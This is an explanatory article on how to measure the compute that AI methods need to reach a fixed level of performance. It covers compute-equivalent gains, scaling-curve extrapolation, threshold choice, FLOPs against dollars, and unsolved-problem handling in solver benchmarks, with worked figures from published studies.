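# Measuring compute requirements across AI paradigms when tasks and benchmarks change

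## Compute requirements and the different questions asked about them

Most artificial intelligence systems perform a great deal of arithmetic. Researchers call the amount performed for a task *compute* and usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. The plural, FLOPs, means a number of operations, although hardware makers use a nearly identical abbreviation for operations per second.

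Neural networks, the systems behind most current AI, need compute at two stages. During training, a program feeds the network examples and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that its outputs improve. During inference, people run the trained network to get answers.

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates the compute used to train AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the present wave of interest in neural networks. One pass of an image through the network takes about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps of two FLOPs each. Training on the image takes three times as much computation, and the training went through 1.2 million images 90 times, for a total of about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. A cruder estimate from the hardware (two graphics cards running for five to six days at a third of their rated speed) gives 5 × 10¹⁷. The researchers aimed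 only to be right within a factor of two or three. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such figures, the largest known training run as of mid-2026, for the language model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, which is roughly a billion times the AlexNet figure.

A *paradigm* here is a broad way of building AI systems. Examples include hand-written rules with search, recurrent networks (which read a text one piece at a time), and Transformers (the 2017 design that relates all the pieces of a text to one another). The boundaries between paradigms are loose. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) lists landmarks from the neural networks of the 1950s to models that reason step by step before answering (2024), and they differ in how new a paradigm each one began. When one method replaces another, people want to know whether the new one needs more compute or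 less.

### Falling requirements, growing training runs

The question of how much compute AI requires has two common readings. One concerns the *compute requirement*, the least compute a given method needs to reach a stated level of performance on a stated task. The other concerns how much compute the leading systems of each period use. People often answer one question when asked the other.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained successive image classifiers until each matched AlexNet's accuracy. They found that the compute needed to reach that accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, and compared this with the 300,000-fold growth in the compute used for the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018.

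Both figures can be right because they measure different things. The 44-fold fall is for one task at a fixed score, 79.1% "top-5" accuracy on the ImageNet picture collection, which means that the correct label is among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of pictures. The 300,000-fold rise is across different tasks, since it starts at AlexNet, which classifies images, and ends at AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go. It shows how much compute developers were willing and able to use, not whether any particular task came to need more or less of it.

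Better methods can even increase spending. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an *access effect*, where the cost of reaching a given performance falls over time, from a *performance effect*, where a given budget buys more performance. On a graph of performance against budget, the same improvement shifts the curve both left and up. A developer can use it to save money or to build a better model.

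As compute requirements have fallen, developers have mostly trained better models instead of using less compute. In early 2025 commentators predicted that demand for AI chips would fall, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its language model V3 with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. Epoch AI argued the opposite in its newsletter at the time, because spending on AI compute had grown by more than three orders of magnitude while requirements were falling. This link between falling requirements and rising spending is economic, and it could break. Epoch AI noted that spending on computers as a share of the US economy rose until 2000 and then declined, even though computing kept getting cheaper, and that AI could follow the same path if people run out of new uses for it.

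The growth trend in training compute had not broken by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated that November, puts growth for frontier language models at 5-fold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. For the compute needed to reach a fixed capability, a 2026 issue of Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of a 10-fold fall each year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. That wide interval suggests that compute requirements are much harder to measure than the compute developers use.

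### Compute-equivalent gain and the scaling curve

To state how much a new method helps, researchers need a common unit, since five points on a mathematics test and five points on a reading test are different achievements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute as that unit. Train a model without the improvement, using compute C. Train another with the improvement, again using C, and note its higher score. Then estimate C′, the compute with which the unimproved method would reach that higher score. The *compute-equivalent gain* is

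gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the improvement on a test equals what five times as much training compute would give. The gain can vary by test. Toolformer, a small language model that can use a calculator and a search engine, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of arithmetic and factual knowledge. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests exceeds 20. On question answering, Toolformer outperformed a larger model with only about 7 times its training compute.

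The awkward step is the estimate of C′, because often nobody has trained the old method at that size. Researchers then rely on a *scaling curve*, the relation between a method's compute and its performance. A common form is

L = E + A·C^(−a)

L is the loss, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. E is the part of the loss that compute cannot remove, because text is never fully predictable. A sets the height of the curve, and the exponent a sets how quickly it falls. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted such curves to small language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that a was about 0.093 for a modern Transformer. With that exponent, ten times the compute removes about 19% of the loss above E.

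Solving the equation for compute gives C = (A / (L − E))^(1/a), and dividing the old method's C by the new one's gives the gain at any loss. If both methods have the same E and the same exponent a, the loss cancels and the gain is a constant, (A_old / A_new)^(1/a). The two curves are then parallel lines on logarithmic axes when E is subtracted from the loss, and a single figure for the gain is correct at every scale.

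If the exponents differ, no single number describes the gain, because it changes with the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs, the recurrent networks that Transformers replaced. Together with the Transformer's exponent, this implies that each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the Transformer's gain by about 1.9. Gundlach and colleagues therefore replace the single number with a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C / f(C) to match the old method with compute C. An improvement whose f(C) changes with C is a *scale-dependent improvement*.

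The gain from a new training method need not rise steadily with compute. Gundlach and colleagues derive the gain for a change made around 2022, when developers learned to divide a training budget more evenly between a larger network and more text than an influential 2020 study had advised. Their formula gives a gain by a factor of about 1.5 at 10¹⁷ FLOPs, almost exactly 1 at 10¹⁹, 1.8 at 10²¹ and 7 at 10²³, so an experiment at 10¹⁹ would have shown no benefit. These values come from a fitted equation, not paired training runs, so their precision is doubtful, but the fall and later rise are a good reason to distrust any gain quoted without a scale.

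### Effective compute and its baseline

*Effective compute* combines the two trends in one number:

effective compute = compute-equivalent gain over a baseline method × actual training compute

Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold growth of the largest runs by a 25-fold efficiency gain and got a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute over six years. The 25-fold figure is the part of the 44-fold gain that researchers had achieved by 2018. The calculation applies a gain measured at AlexNet's accuracy to much larger runs on other tasks, which is safe only if the curves stay parallel over the whole distance and progress in image recognition is typical of progress elsewhere. Hernandez and Brown call this more speculative than the rest of their work. They suspect that 25 is too low, partly because compute requirements in machine translation fell 61-fold in three years. They may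 be right, but the data are not enough to determine how much higher the figure should be.

Effective compute is also meaningful only relative to a stated reference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a study of compute as a trigger for regulation, gives the example of "4× effective compute relative to GPT-4 test loss". A different reference could give a different multiple for the same model.

The choice of baseline method can matter even more. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, that all use a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. The gain of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary Transformers stays at 2. Both calculations use the same models, and no new method is introduced after the first year. The 63% arises because the gap between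 LSTMs and these Transformers widens as compute increases.

### Operations or dollars

The choice of unit, such as FLOPs or dollars, can change the result by an order of magnitude. Hernandez and Brown also looked at a stricter target than AlexNet's, the 92.9% top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network. The FLOPs needed to reach it fell about 10-fold, while the cost, they report, fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60.

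The prices come from Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench*, a contest that ran until March 2020, in which teams trained a classifier to 93% on ImageNet and reported the cost of the rented cloud machines. Pilz and colleagues relate the two units through a chain in which the hardware determines how many operations a dollar buys and the algorithm determines how much performance those operations yield. A price in dollars covers the whole chain, so it falls when chips improve, when cloud companies cut their charges, and when programmers keep a larger share of each chip busy, even if the number of operations stays the same.

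The dated entries on Stanford DAWN's leaderboard make it possible to check the 184-fold figure.

| Date | Network | Hardware | Training time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | ResNet-152 | 4 M60 graphics processors | 13 days 11 hours | $2,323.39 |
| October 2017 | ResNet-152 | 8 K80 graphics processors | 10 days 4 hours | $1,112.64 |
| March 2018 | ResNet-50 | Google Cloud TPU | 12 hours 27 minutes | $82.07 |
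| April 2018 | ResNet-50 | Google Cloud TPU | 8 hours 53 minutes | $58.53 |
| September 2018 | ResNet-50 | Google Cloud TPU | 2 hours 45 minutes | $12.60 |

Hernandez and Brown date the $12.60 run to September 2017, before the entry it improved on, but the correct date is September 2018. They also start from the more expensive of two runs that the organisers submitted in the same month. The organisers' summary, *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results*, starts from the cheaper run, at $1,112.64, which makes the fall in price 88-fold.

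The two ratios do not cover the same period either. The dollar figure spans eleven months, and the FLOP figure spans about four years, ending in May 2019. For the FLOP figure, the table that OpenAI published alongside the study lists 17 teraflop/s-days for the old network and 0.75 for the new one (one teraflop/s-day is 8.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs). These differ by a factor of 23, but the table gives the reduction as 10.

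Prices on the leaderboard depend on more than the amount of arithmetic. Entrants moved from older graphics processors to Google's specialised chips, and from a 152-layer network to a 50-layer one. The three Google entries list the same hardware, but their cost divided by training time was about $6.60 an hour in March and April and $4.60 in September. The lower hourly rate accounts for a factor of 1.4 in the 6.5-fold fall in cost from March to September. Shorter training time accounts for the remaining factor of 4.5, but the leaderboard does not record how much of that came from fewer operations and how much from higher chip utilisation.

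Dollars are the right unit for asking who can afford to train a model. FLOPs are better for comparing methods from different decades because they leave out the price of chips, but they also leave out real progress. For example, Gundlach and colleagues mention Flash Attention, which organises a Transformer's calculations to save time and energy without changing the FLOP count.

### Why forecasters need the number

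Some forecasts of advanced AI are calculated from an estimate of the compute it would require. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published Bio Anchors, a forecast of when AI would match human abilities in general. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), Cotra estimated how many FLOPs such a system would take and how fast the industry's supply of FLOPs was growing, then calculated the date by division. The review finds the premises impressively accurate but the conclusion about twenty years too late.

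The requirement is the least reliable term in that division. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* calls estimating it the hard part, and *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* describes published views that differ by orders of magnitude. The effect of an error on the forecast depends on how fast compute grows. If compute grows 5-fold a year, a requirement that is ten times too high makes the forecast date about 1.4 years too late. If compute only doubled every two years, the date would be more than six years too late.

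A forecaster who estimates the requirement with today's methods in mind also assumes that it will hold for whatever methods exist when the compute arrives, or that a known correction will do. Many forecasts use a smooth yearly efficiency gain as the correction, regardless of scale, and Gundlach and colleagues object to exactly that. A correction taken from past changes of paradigm is only as good as the comparisons behind it, and whoever makes such a comparison has to settle the following:

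- the task, and the *performance threshold*, meaning the score or loss that both methods must reach
- the baseline method, and how much effort goes into tuning it
- what to do when the old method never reached the threshold at any size
- whether to train both methods afresh or to estimate from models that others have published
- how to connect scores when a benchmark becomes too easy and another replaces it
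- whether to add *search compute*, which a system spends exploring moves or lines of reasoning before it answers, to training compute
- where to draw the *accounting boundary*: whether data, the compute that produced the data, failed experiments and human work count as inputs
- the unit, and the dates between which the comparison runs

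## Choosing the performance level to hold fixed

A compute requirement depends on the performance threshold, so anyone comparing two methods has to choose a threshold before measuring. Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers is the standard example. Its networks, from 2012 to 2019, are now of historical interest, but the procedure is simple and the published details show how much each decision matters.

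### The AlexNet procedure

Hernandez and Brown set the threshold at 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the score of a public re-implementation of AlexNet. (The original AlexNet paper reported 83.0%, possibly because its authors tested the network differently.) They trained 15 networks from public code, including AlexNet. For each one they counted the *epochs*, or passes through the 1.28 million training images, that it took to match AlexNet. The figures for a sixteenth network, EfficientNet-b0, came from its developers. The formula is

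compute = FLOPs per image × images per epoch × epochs needed

AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image, and EfficientNet-b0 took 4 epochs at 0.39 billion. Each epoch has the same number of images for both, so the gain is (90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39), or a factor of about 44.

Part of this gain comes from fewer epochs and part from less arithmetic in each epoch. The table gives both parts for AlexNet and the networks that later held the efficiency record.

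| Network | Epochs needed | Billion operations per image | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from cheaper epochs | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 90 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 8 | 2.00 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 11 | 0.57 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 24 | 0.14 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 20 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
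| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 4 | 0.39 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet does 2.6 times as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet, but it needs less total training compute because it trains for so few epochs. The ShuffleNets need more epochs than GoogLeNet, but each epoch takes very little compute.

These operation counts are comparable only with each other. Hernandez and Brown's total for AlexNet is 2.7 × 10¹⁷, a little over half of what OpenAI had estimated in 2018. Their counting tool seems to treat a multiply-and-add step as one operation instead of two. This does not change the ratio of 44, because the tool counts both networks the same way. But dividing the 2018 hardware-based total for AlexNet (5.8 teraflop/s-days) by the 2020 total for EfficientNet-b0 (0.069) would give a gain of about 84.

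Some newer networks needed more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy. VGG-11 needed 1.4 times as much, although its top-5 accuracy when fully trained was about 87%, well above AlexNet's. ResNet-50, which reached 93%, needed only 2.2 times less compute than AlexNet because it was larger than the task required. When Hernandez and Brown shrank a ResNet-50 to a more suitable size, the compute it needed fell by another factor of 2.1. A fair measurement therefore also has to match the network's size to the chosen performance level.

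### Early stopping, tuning and luck

AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs. The remaining 28 epochs used almost a third of the compute and added 0.3 percentage points. Hernandez and Brown note that if AlexNet's developers had stopped at epoch 62, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Learning curves flatten towards the end of training, so a threshold set at the old method's best score includes the least efficient part of its training.

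The figure for EfficientNet-b0 is also sensitive to small changes in the epoch count. Training is counted in whole epochs, and five epochs instead of four would have given a gain of 36, while three would have given 59. The developers had also shortened the network's warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) rises to its full value, to one epoch. The usual five would have been longer than the four-epoch run.

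The learning rate mattered for the other networks too. The standard schedule cuts it tenfold at fixed points, and many networks matched AlexNet's accuracy at exactly 31 epochs, when the first cut came, so their measured compute depended mostly on the schedule. Hernandez and Brown replaced the steps with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, although the networks' final accuracy hardly changed.

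Hernandez and Brown did little other tuning, which they argue makes the 44-fold figure conservative. AlexNet's developers had optimised its settings for its own final accuracy, while the newer networks' settings were meant for higher accuracy. Their argument is convincing for most of the networks, but less so for EfficientNet-b0, because its warm-up was specially shortened.

Other experiments suggest that tuning can matter even more. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tried 100 settings for each of four training algorithms on eight tasks. Each setting performed at least 17% worse on at least one task than the best setting for that task.

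They also trained an image classifier with two algorithms, Nesterov and AdamW, which reached test errors of 3.8% and 4.1%. After a small change to the last block of the network, Nesterov's error rose to 7.3%, while AdamW's was 4.2%. Adding a warm-up of 1,000 steps brought Nesterov's error back to 3.8%. If the threshold were 4%, Nesterov would reach it on the altered network with the warm-up but not without it.

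Dahl and colleagues conclude that comparisons should treat the tuning procedure as part of the method. They also point out that later research traced most of EfficientNet's reported advantage to a better training procedure. Older networks could presumably have used some of that procedure too, in which case part of the 44-fold gain came from the training procedure and not from the network's design.

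Finally, whether and when a run reaches the target depends partly on luck. Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*, reran leading entries from that contest. Training times for the same entry typically varied by 2% to 12% of their average. One entry reached the target in only 80% of runs, and another in only 60%. If failed runs last as long as successful ones, a 60% success rate means that each success takes about 1.7 times as long, on average, as a single run. In a similar contest that the paper examined, most of the variation in training time came from the number of epochs, so it would affect a count of operations too.

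### Other tasks, and capabilities that nobody had before

Hernandez and Brown made rougher estimates for translation and games. For English-to-French translation, the threshold was a BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations. The 2014 recurrent system Seq2Seq scored 34.8 after about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs of training. The smaller version of the 2017 Transformer passed that score about 20% of the way through a training run of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, which gives a 61-fold gain. The larger Transformer had a 9-fold gain over GNMT, a recurrent system from 2016 that scored 39.92. The difference between the two gains can't be attributed to the threshold alone, because the baseline and the size of the Transformer also changed.

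In Go, AlphaZero's full training run used 4.4 times less compute than that of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so reaching the same level took 8 times less compute about a year later. In the video game Dota 2, OpenAI retrained its system from scratch and matched the original with 5 times less compute. The original needed some of its compute because the game's publisher changed the rules about every two weeks during the ten months of training. Hernandez and Brown treat the game results separately from the ImageNet trend because each covers a short period and mostly reflects one group improving its own system.

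All these measurements begin once the old system has reached the threshold. Hernandez and Brown argue that more of the progress happens earlier, when better methods make a new capability possible. AlphaGo's predecessor in this argument is DQN, a 2013 program that learned Atari games. They suggest that scaling it up until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times AlphaGo's compute or more. Starting from brute-force search would make the factor astronomical. Similarly, AlexNet's accuracy was unprecedented, and the 44-fold figure leaves that gain out. OpenAI's own summary of the study compares the pattern to the "tick-tock" of chip development, where a new capability first takes a lot of compute and later versions take less.

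This argument is probably right about the direction of the effect, but the size is a guess because nobody has trained a DQN at that scale. For such cases, Hernandez and Brown recommend showing the whole scaling curve, since a single extremely large factor may not mean much.

### How the threshold moves the result

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, examined the choice of threshold by estimating how long the compute needed to reach each of five levels of top-1 accuracy on ImageNet takes to halve. Top-1 accuracy counts only the network's single best guess. The last column below converts each halving time into a yearly fall in compute.

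| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) | Equivalent fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9-fold |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0-fold |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5-fold |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7-fold |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000-fold |

When the performance threshold is easy, an old method can reach it with moderately more compute, so growth in compute seems to explain most of the progress. When the threshold is hard, the old method may need an arbitrarily large amount of compute, so better methods seem to explain almost all the progress.

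The ratio of the compute an old method needs to the compute a new one needs can depend heavily on the error level held fixed. Suppose the old method's error, in percent, is 12 + 40/√C and the new method's is 6 + 40/√C, where C is compute in some convenient unit. To reach an error of 32%, the old method needs 4 units and the new one about 2.4, a ratio of 1.7. The ratio rises to 2.6 at 22% error, 16 at 14%, and about 170 at 12.5%. The old method can't reach 12% with any amount of compute.

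Erdil and Besiroglu correctly summarise their table as showing variation by about a factor of ten, but nearly all of it comes from the last row, the 88% level. The halving time falls by less than a third between 60% and 84%. The 88% level is slightly above the roughly 87% that the best networks of the time reached without additional training data. Erdil and Besiroglu do not explain how they derived the halving times, so it is hard to know how much of the last figure reflects real networks. The table is good evidence against setting a threshold at the limit of what any method has reached, but much weaker evidence that the choice of threshold matters a great deal elsewhere.

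The table also casts doubt on one of Erdil and Besiroglu's explanations for why their estimate differs from Hernandez and Brown's. Their overall estimate, from a statistical model fitted to published results, is a halving time of nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25, whereas Hernandez and Brown's is 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the difference partly to Hernandez and Brown's low threshold, which was AlexNet's accuracy. But AlexNet's top-1 accuracy is about 63%, and Erdil and Besiroglu's table gives a halving time of less than eight months at 60%. Most of the gap must come from something else, such as which networks each study included or whether its authors retrained them. Hernandez and Brown were also surprised to get almost the same halving time, 17 months, at the stricter target of ResNet-50's accuracy. That is only weak evidence against the threshold explanation, because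 it depends on the 10-fold gain that OpenAI's published compute totals do not reproduce.

For language models, the results vary far more. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, scores models on an average of ten benchmarks and tracks the least training compute any model had used to reach each of twelve score levels. The median fall across levels is 16-fold a year, but the fall is about 30,000-fold at a score of 45 and about 2-fold at a score of 50. The falls do not grow steadily with difficulty as they do in the ImageNet table, so much of this variation is probably noise from having few models at each level. The 2-fold figure, for instance, comes from two models released 36 days apart. A reader suspected that the results were due to two models that used unusually large amounts of compute. Rerunning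 the analysis without them left the median at 16-fold and lowered a weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold.

Changing the threshold can even reverse which method is better. Dahl and colleagues plot two ResNet-50 training runs whose error curves cross several times. One run leads for much of the training, but the other overtakes it near the end and finishes with 24.0% error, compared with 24.4% for the first. Which run is faster therefore depends on the target error.

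### Which level to choose

The old method's best performance is a good level to start with because both methods have reached it, so the comparison needs no extrapolation. The drawbacks of this level are that the old method's learning curve is flat there and that developers rarely design a new method for such a low score.

With a low threshold, the new method also reaches the target early in its training, when measurements are least reliable. The organisers of MLPerf, an industry contest in training speed, avoided low thresholds for this reason. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) shows five runs of ResNet-50 that differ much more in the first 30 epochs than later. The organisers also wanted to rule out shortcuts that save time early but harm the final result. For example, arithmetic with fewer digits can look harmless until late in training.

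The new method's performance level is closer to what people care about, since nobody now trains a network to match AlexNet. It is the natural choice for asking what a change of paradigm made possible. However, the old method has often never reached that level, so researchers must either extrapolate its curve or leave the gain unquantified. It also helps to choose a level slightly below the new method's best score, because the new method's learning curve flattens too.

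A performance level tied to the newest results will change as results improve. MLPerf's organisers raised the ResNet-50 target from 74.9% to 75.9% top-1 accuracy between two rounds six months apart. They also set separate translation targets of 21.8 BLEU for the recurrent GNMT and 25.0 for the Transformer, on different datasets. Separate targets work for comparing computers, which is MLPerf's purpose, but they provide no common level at which to compare the recurrent and Transformer paradigms.

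Researchers can also fix the level by what a system can be used to do. A company might need translations good enough to publish after light editing, or a regulator might worry about a particular dangerous ability. Such a level stays the same when methods change, and measuring the compute needed to reach it answers a practical question. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, considers the compute needed to train a catastrophically dangerous model. If that requirement falls far enough, developers could train such a model below a legal compute threshold or on a small cluster that nobody monitors. The study cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold each year. A 100-fold fall would take a little over four years at the slow rate and just over one year at the fast rate.

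Translating a use into a benchmark score is difficult. No agreed benchmark result marks the point at which a model becomes catastrophically dangerous, so the analyst has to pick a proxy, which again means choosing a threshold. Games are easier because the performance level can be the strength of a particular opponent.

### Reporting a range

A range of performance levels is the best default for comparing paradigms, because the gain often changes with scale. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, cited in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the Transformer's gain over an LSTM rose from 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOPs to 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats past algorithmic progress as having largely favoured large scales. A range would show how the gain changes and whether the curves cross.

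Researchers should choose the performance levels before they see the results. Otherwise, they could too easily pick the level that makes a favoured method look good. Dahl and colleagues concede that any target is somewhat arbitrary, and they give that as a reason to set it in advance.

The performance levels should be spaced by proportional reductions in error, not equal steps in accuracy. Hernandez and Brown observe that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. The first step removes almost all the errors, while the second removes fewer than half. Error rates of 40%, 20% and 10% would therefore be more informative than accuracies of 60%, 65% and 70%.

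Learning curves can fill in such a series with little extra compute, because every training run passes through many levels on its way to the last. But a run planned for 90 epochs seldom uses the least compute needed to reach a level it passes at epoch 30, as the networks that all matched AlexNet at epoch 31 showed. A point on the curve is therefore only an upper limit on the requirement. Where the budget allows, it is better to train each method separately for each level, at a suitable size and with the same amount of tuning. Several runs per level would show how much the results vary and how often the method fails to reach the level.

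The highest level at which researchers measure the compute gain should be near the old method's best, and they should also report the gain at a slightly lower level. For AlexNet, that would have meant reporting a 30-fold gain at 78.8% alongside the 44-fold gain at 79.1%, which would have shown how steeply the gain rose between the two levels. If researchers can report only one figure, the slightly lower level is safer. If the gain was still growing at that level, the figure will probably understate the gain at higher levels, and they should say so.

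It is also better to give the factor and the dates first and a yearly rate second, if at all. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which measures falls in training compute at several fixed levels of capability, includes an extreme case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about 5 times less training compute. "5-fold, one month apart" is a reasonable description of the two models, but compounding that monthly rate over a year gives a fall of roughly 240 million-fold.

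If the fixed performance level is higher than any the old method has reached, the entry should read "not reached". Any extrapolated factor should go in a separate column, along with the largest amount of compute at which anyone has tested the old method.

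## When the old method never reached the new level

An entry of "not reached" is accurate, but it leaves the size of the gain open. Researchers who want a number have several options:

- compare the methods only on the tasks or levels where both have results
- run the old method again with much more compute
- extrapolate the old method's scaling curve to the new level
- report a lower bound, based on the most compute anyone has spent on the old method without success
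- call the gain undefined, because the old method levels off short of the target

The choice can change the answer more than a hundredfold. The best-documented case comes from optimisation software, because researchers can still run the old programs on today's computers.

### Unsolved problems and time limits

A mixed-integer program is an optimization problem in which some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as assigning crews to flights at the lowest cost. Software called a solver searches for the best answer. Every new generation of solvers solves problems on which the previous one ran out of time. Anyone calculating an average speed-up must decide how to count those failures.

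When a solver fails to finish a problem, the usual custom is to record the time limit as its solving time. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, cite a comparison by Lodi of the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX, a leading commercial solver. The 2007 version was 67.9 times faster on average, but the 1991 version solved only 15.0% of the problems within the limit of 30,000 seconds (a little over eight hours), against 67.1% for the later one. Recording the limit for unsolved problems can understate the speedup, especially on the problems where the old version is slowest. If the old version would have taken a year and the new one takes 30 seconds, the recorded gain is a factor of 1,000, while the true gain is about a million.

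Another test of CPLEX used the same limit and the same first and last versions, but compared each of twelve releases with the next and multiplied the gains. The product was over 29,000. Each comparison left out the problems that neither of its two releases could solve, which would have counted as no improvement. If every comparison had covered the same problems, the intermediate times would have cancelled and the product would have equalled the direct ratio of 68. The omission probably accounts for most of the difference.

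Koch and colleagues ran their own test on one modern computer, with the best commercial solvers from around 2001 and from 2020. They measured seconds, not FLOPs, and let the new solvers use up to eight processor cores, so part of the gain would not show up in a count of operations. In a standard set of 240 problems, there were 149 that none of the old solvers could solve, even with 24 hours for each. The table shows how the average speed-up on this set depends on the time limit and on the number of seconds assigned to a failure.

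| Time limit | Failure counts as the limit | Failure counts as 10 times the limit | Failure counts as 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

Solver contests commonly use the penalties of 10 and 100 to rank entrants. They are arbitrary as estimates of how long the old solver would have taken, and a tester could make the speed-up as large as they liked by raising the penalties.

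Koch and colleagues therefore report the two groups of problems separately. They give a 50-fold speed-up on the problems that both generations solved, and say that 62% of the 240 problems had become solvable. This is the right way to present such results, but the 50-fold figure is still biased because the problems that the old solvers could finish are mostly ones they were already good at. In an earlier comparison of CPLEX versions from 1997 and 2002, also cited by Koch and colleagues, the average speed-up was about 12-fold over all 758 problems and 528-fold over those that had taken the old version more than 27 hours.

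A lower bound is also possible. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average over the 149 newly solvable problems, and the old ones failed to solve them in 86,400 seconds, so the average gain on those problems is at least 830-fold. Koch and colleagues rightly call that figure misleading as an estimate of the speed-up. It is valid as a bound, but it depends mostly on the time limit chosen for the test. With a one-hour limit, the same reasoning would have given a bound of 35-fold.

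### Giving the old method more compute

Sometimes the old method can reach the new level if it runs for longer, so the speed-up can be measured instead of guessed. This worked for linear programs, which are simpler than mixed-integer programs because they have no whole-number requirement. Given enough time and memory, the old solvers finished every linear program in the test that the new ones could solve, so the measured speed-up of about 9-fold omits very little of the improvement.

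Running the old solvers for longer helps much less with mixed-integer programs. Only 14 problems took them between 2 and 24 hours, so a twelvefold increase in time added very few solutions. Koch and colleagues conclude that faster computers alone do little to make more problems solvable and that the large advances came from better algorithms. A tester who sees this pattern can infer that the missing factor is probably large, even without a number for it.

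Old programs that still run on new machines are rare outside optimisation and chess. For neural networks, researchers usually have to rebuild the old method, train it at small sizes and extrapolate.

### LSTMs against Transformers

In a 2025 study revised in 2026, Gundlach and colleagues rebuilt the LSTM for this purpose. They trained Transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They used the same web text for both, split into the same *tokens*, the pieces of text that a language model predicts one after another. Each network was trained on 40 tokens per parameter. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors.

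Gundlach and colleagues tuned both families the same way. At each of 11 sizes, they tried eight learning rates in short runs, estimated the best one, and fitted a formula that gives the learning rate for any size. Most of the LSTM's other settings came from a 2017 study of well-tuned LSTMs, but the researchers switched off dropout, the practice of randomly disabling parts of a network during training. This lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. They also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse than single-layer ones.

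They then fitted a scaling curve to the best results of each family from 10¹⁶ FLOPs upward, taking 1.9 as the part of the loss that compute cannot remove:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

Solving each equation for C gives the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, which is 3.4 above 1.9. The Transformer needs (86.2 / 3.4)^(1/0.093), or about 1.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. The LSTM needs (39.7 / 3.4)^(1/0.067), or about 8.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, so the gain is about 7-fold. The table also includes a lower loss and the gains Gundlach and colleagues report.

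| Loss above 1.9 | Transformer compute (FLOPs) | LSTM compute (FLOPs) | Gain from the rounded fits | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 1.25 × 10¹⁵ | 8.5 × 10¹⁵ | about 7 | 7.9 |
| 2.5 | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | about 25 | 29 |

The published equations give slightly lower gains than the reported ones because of rounding. The exponent enters as 1/a, so its third digit greatly affects the result. With an LSTM exponent of 0.0667 instead of 0.067, the equations give gains of 8 and 30.

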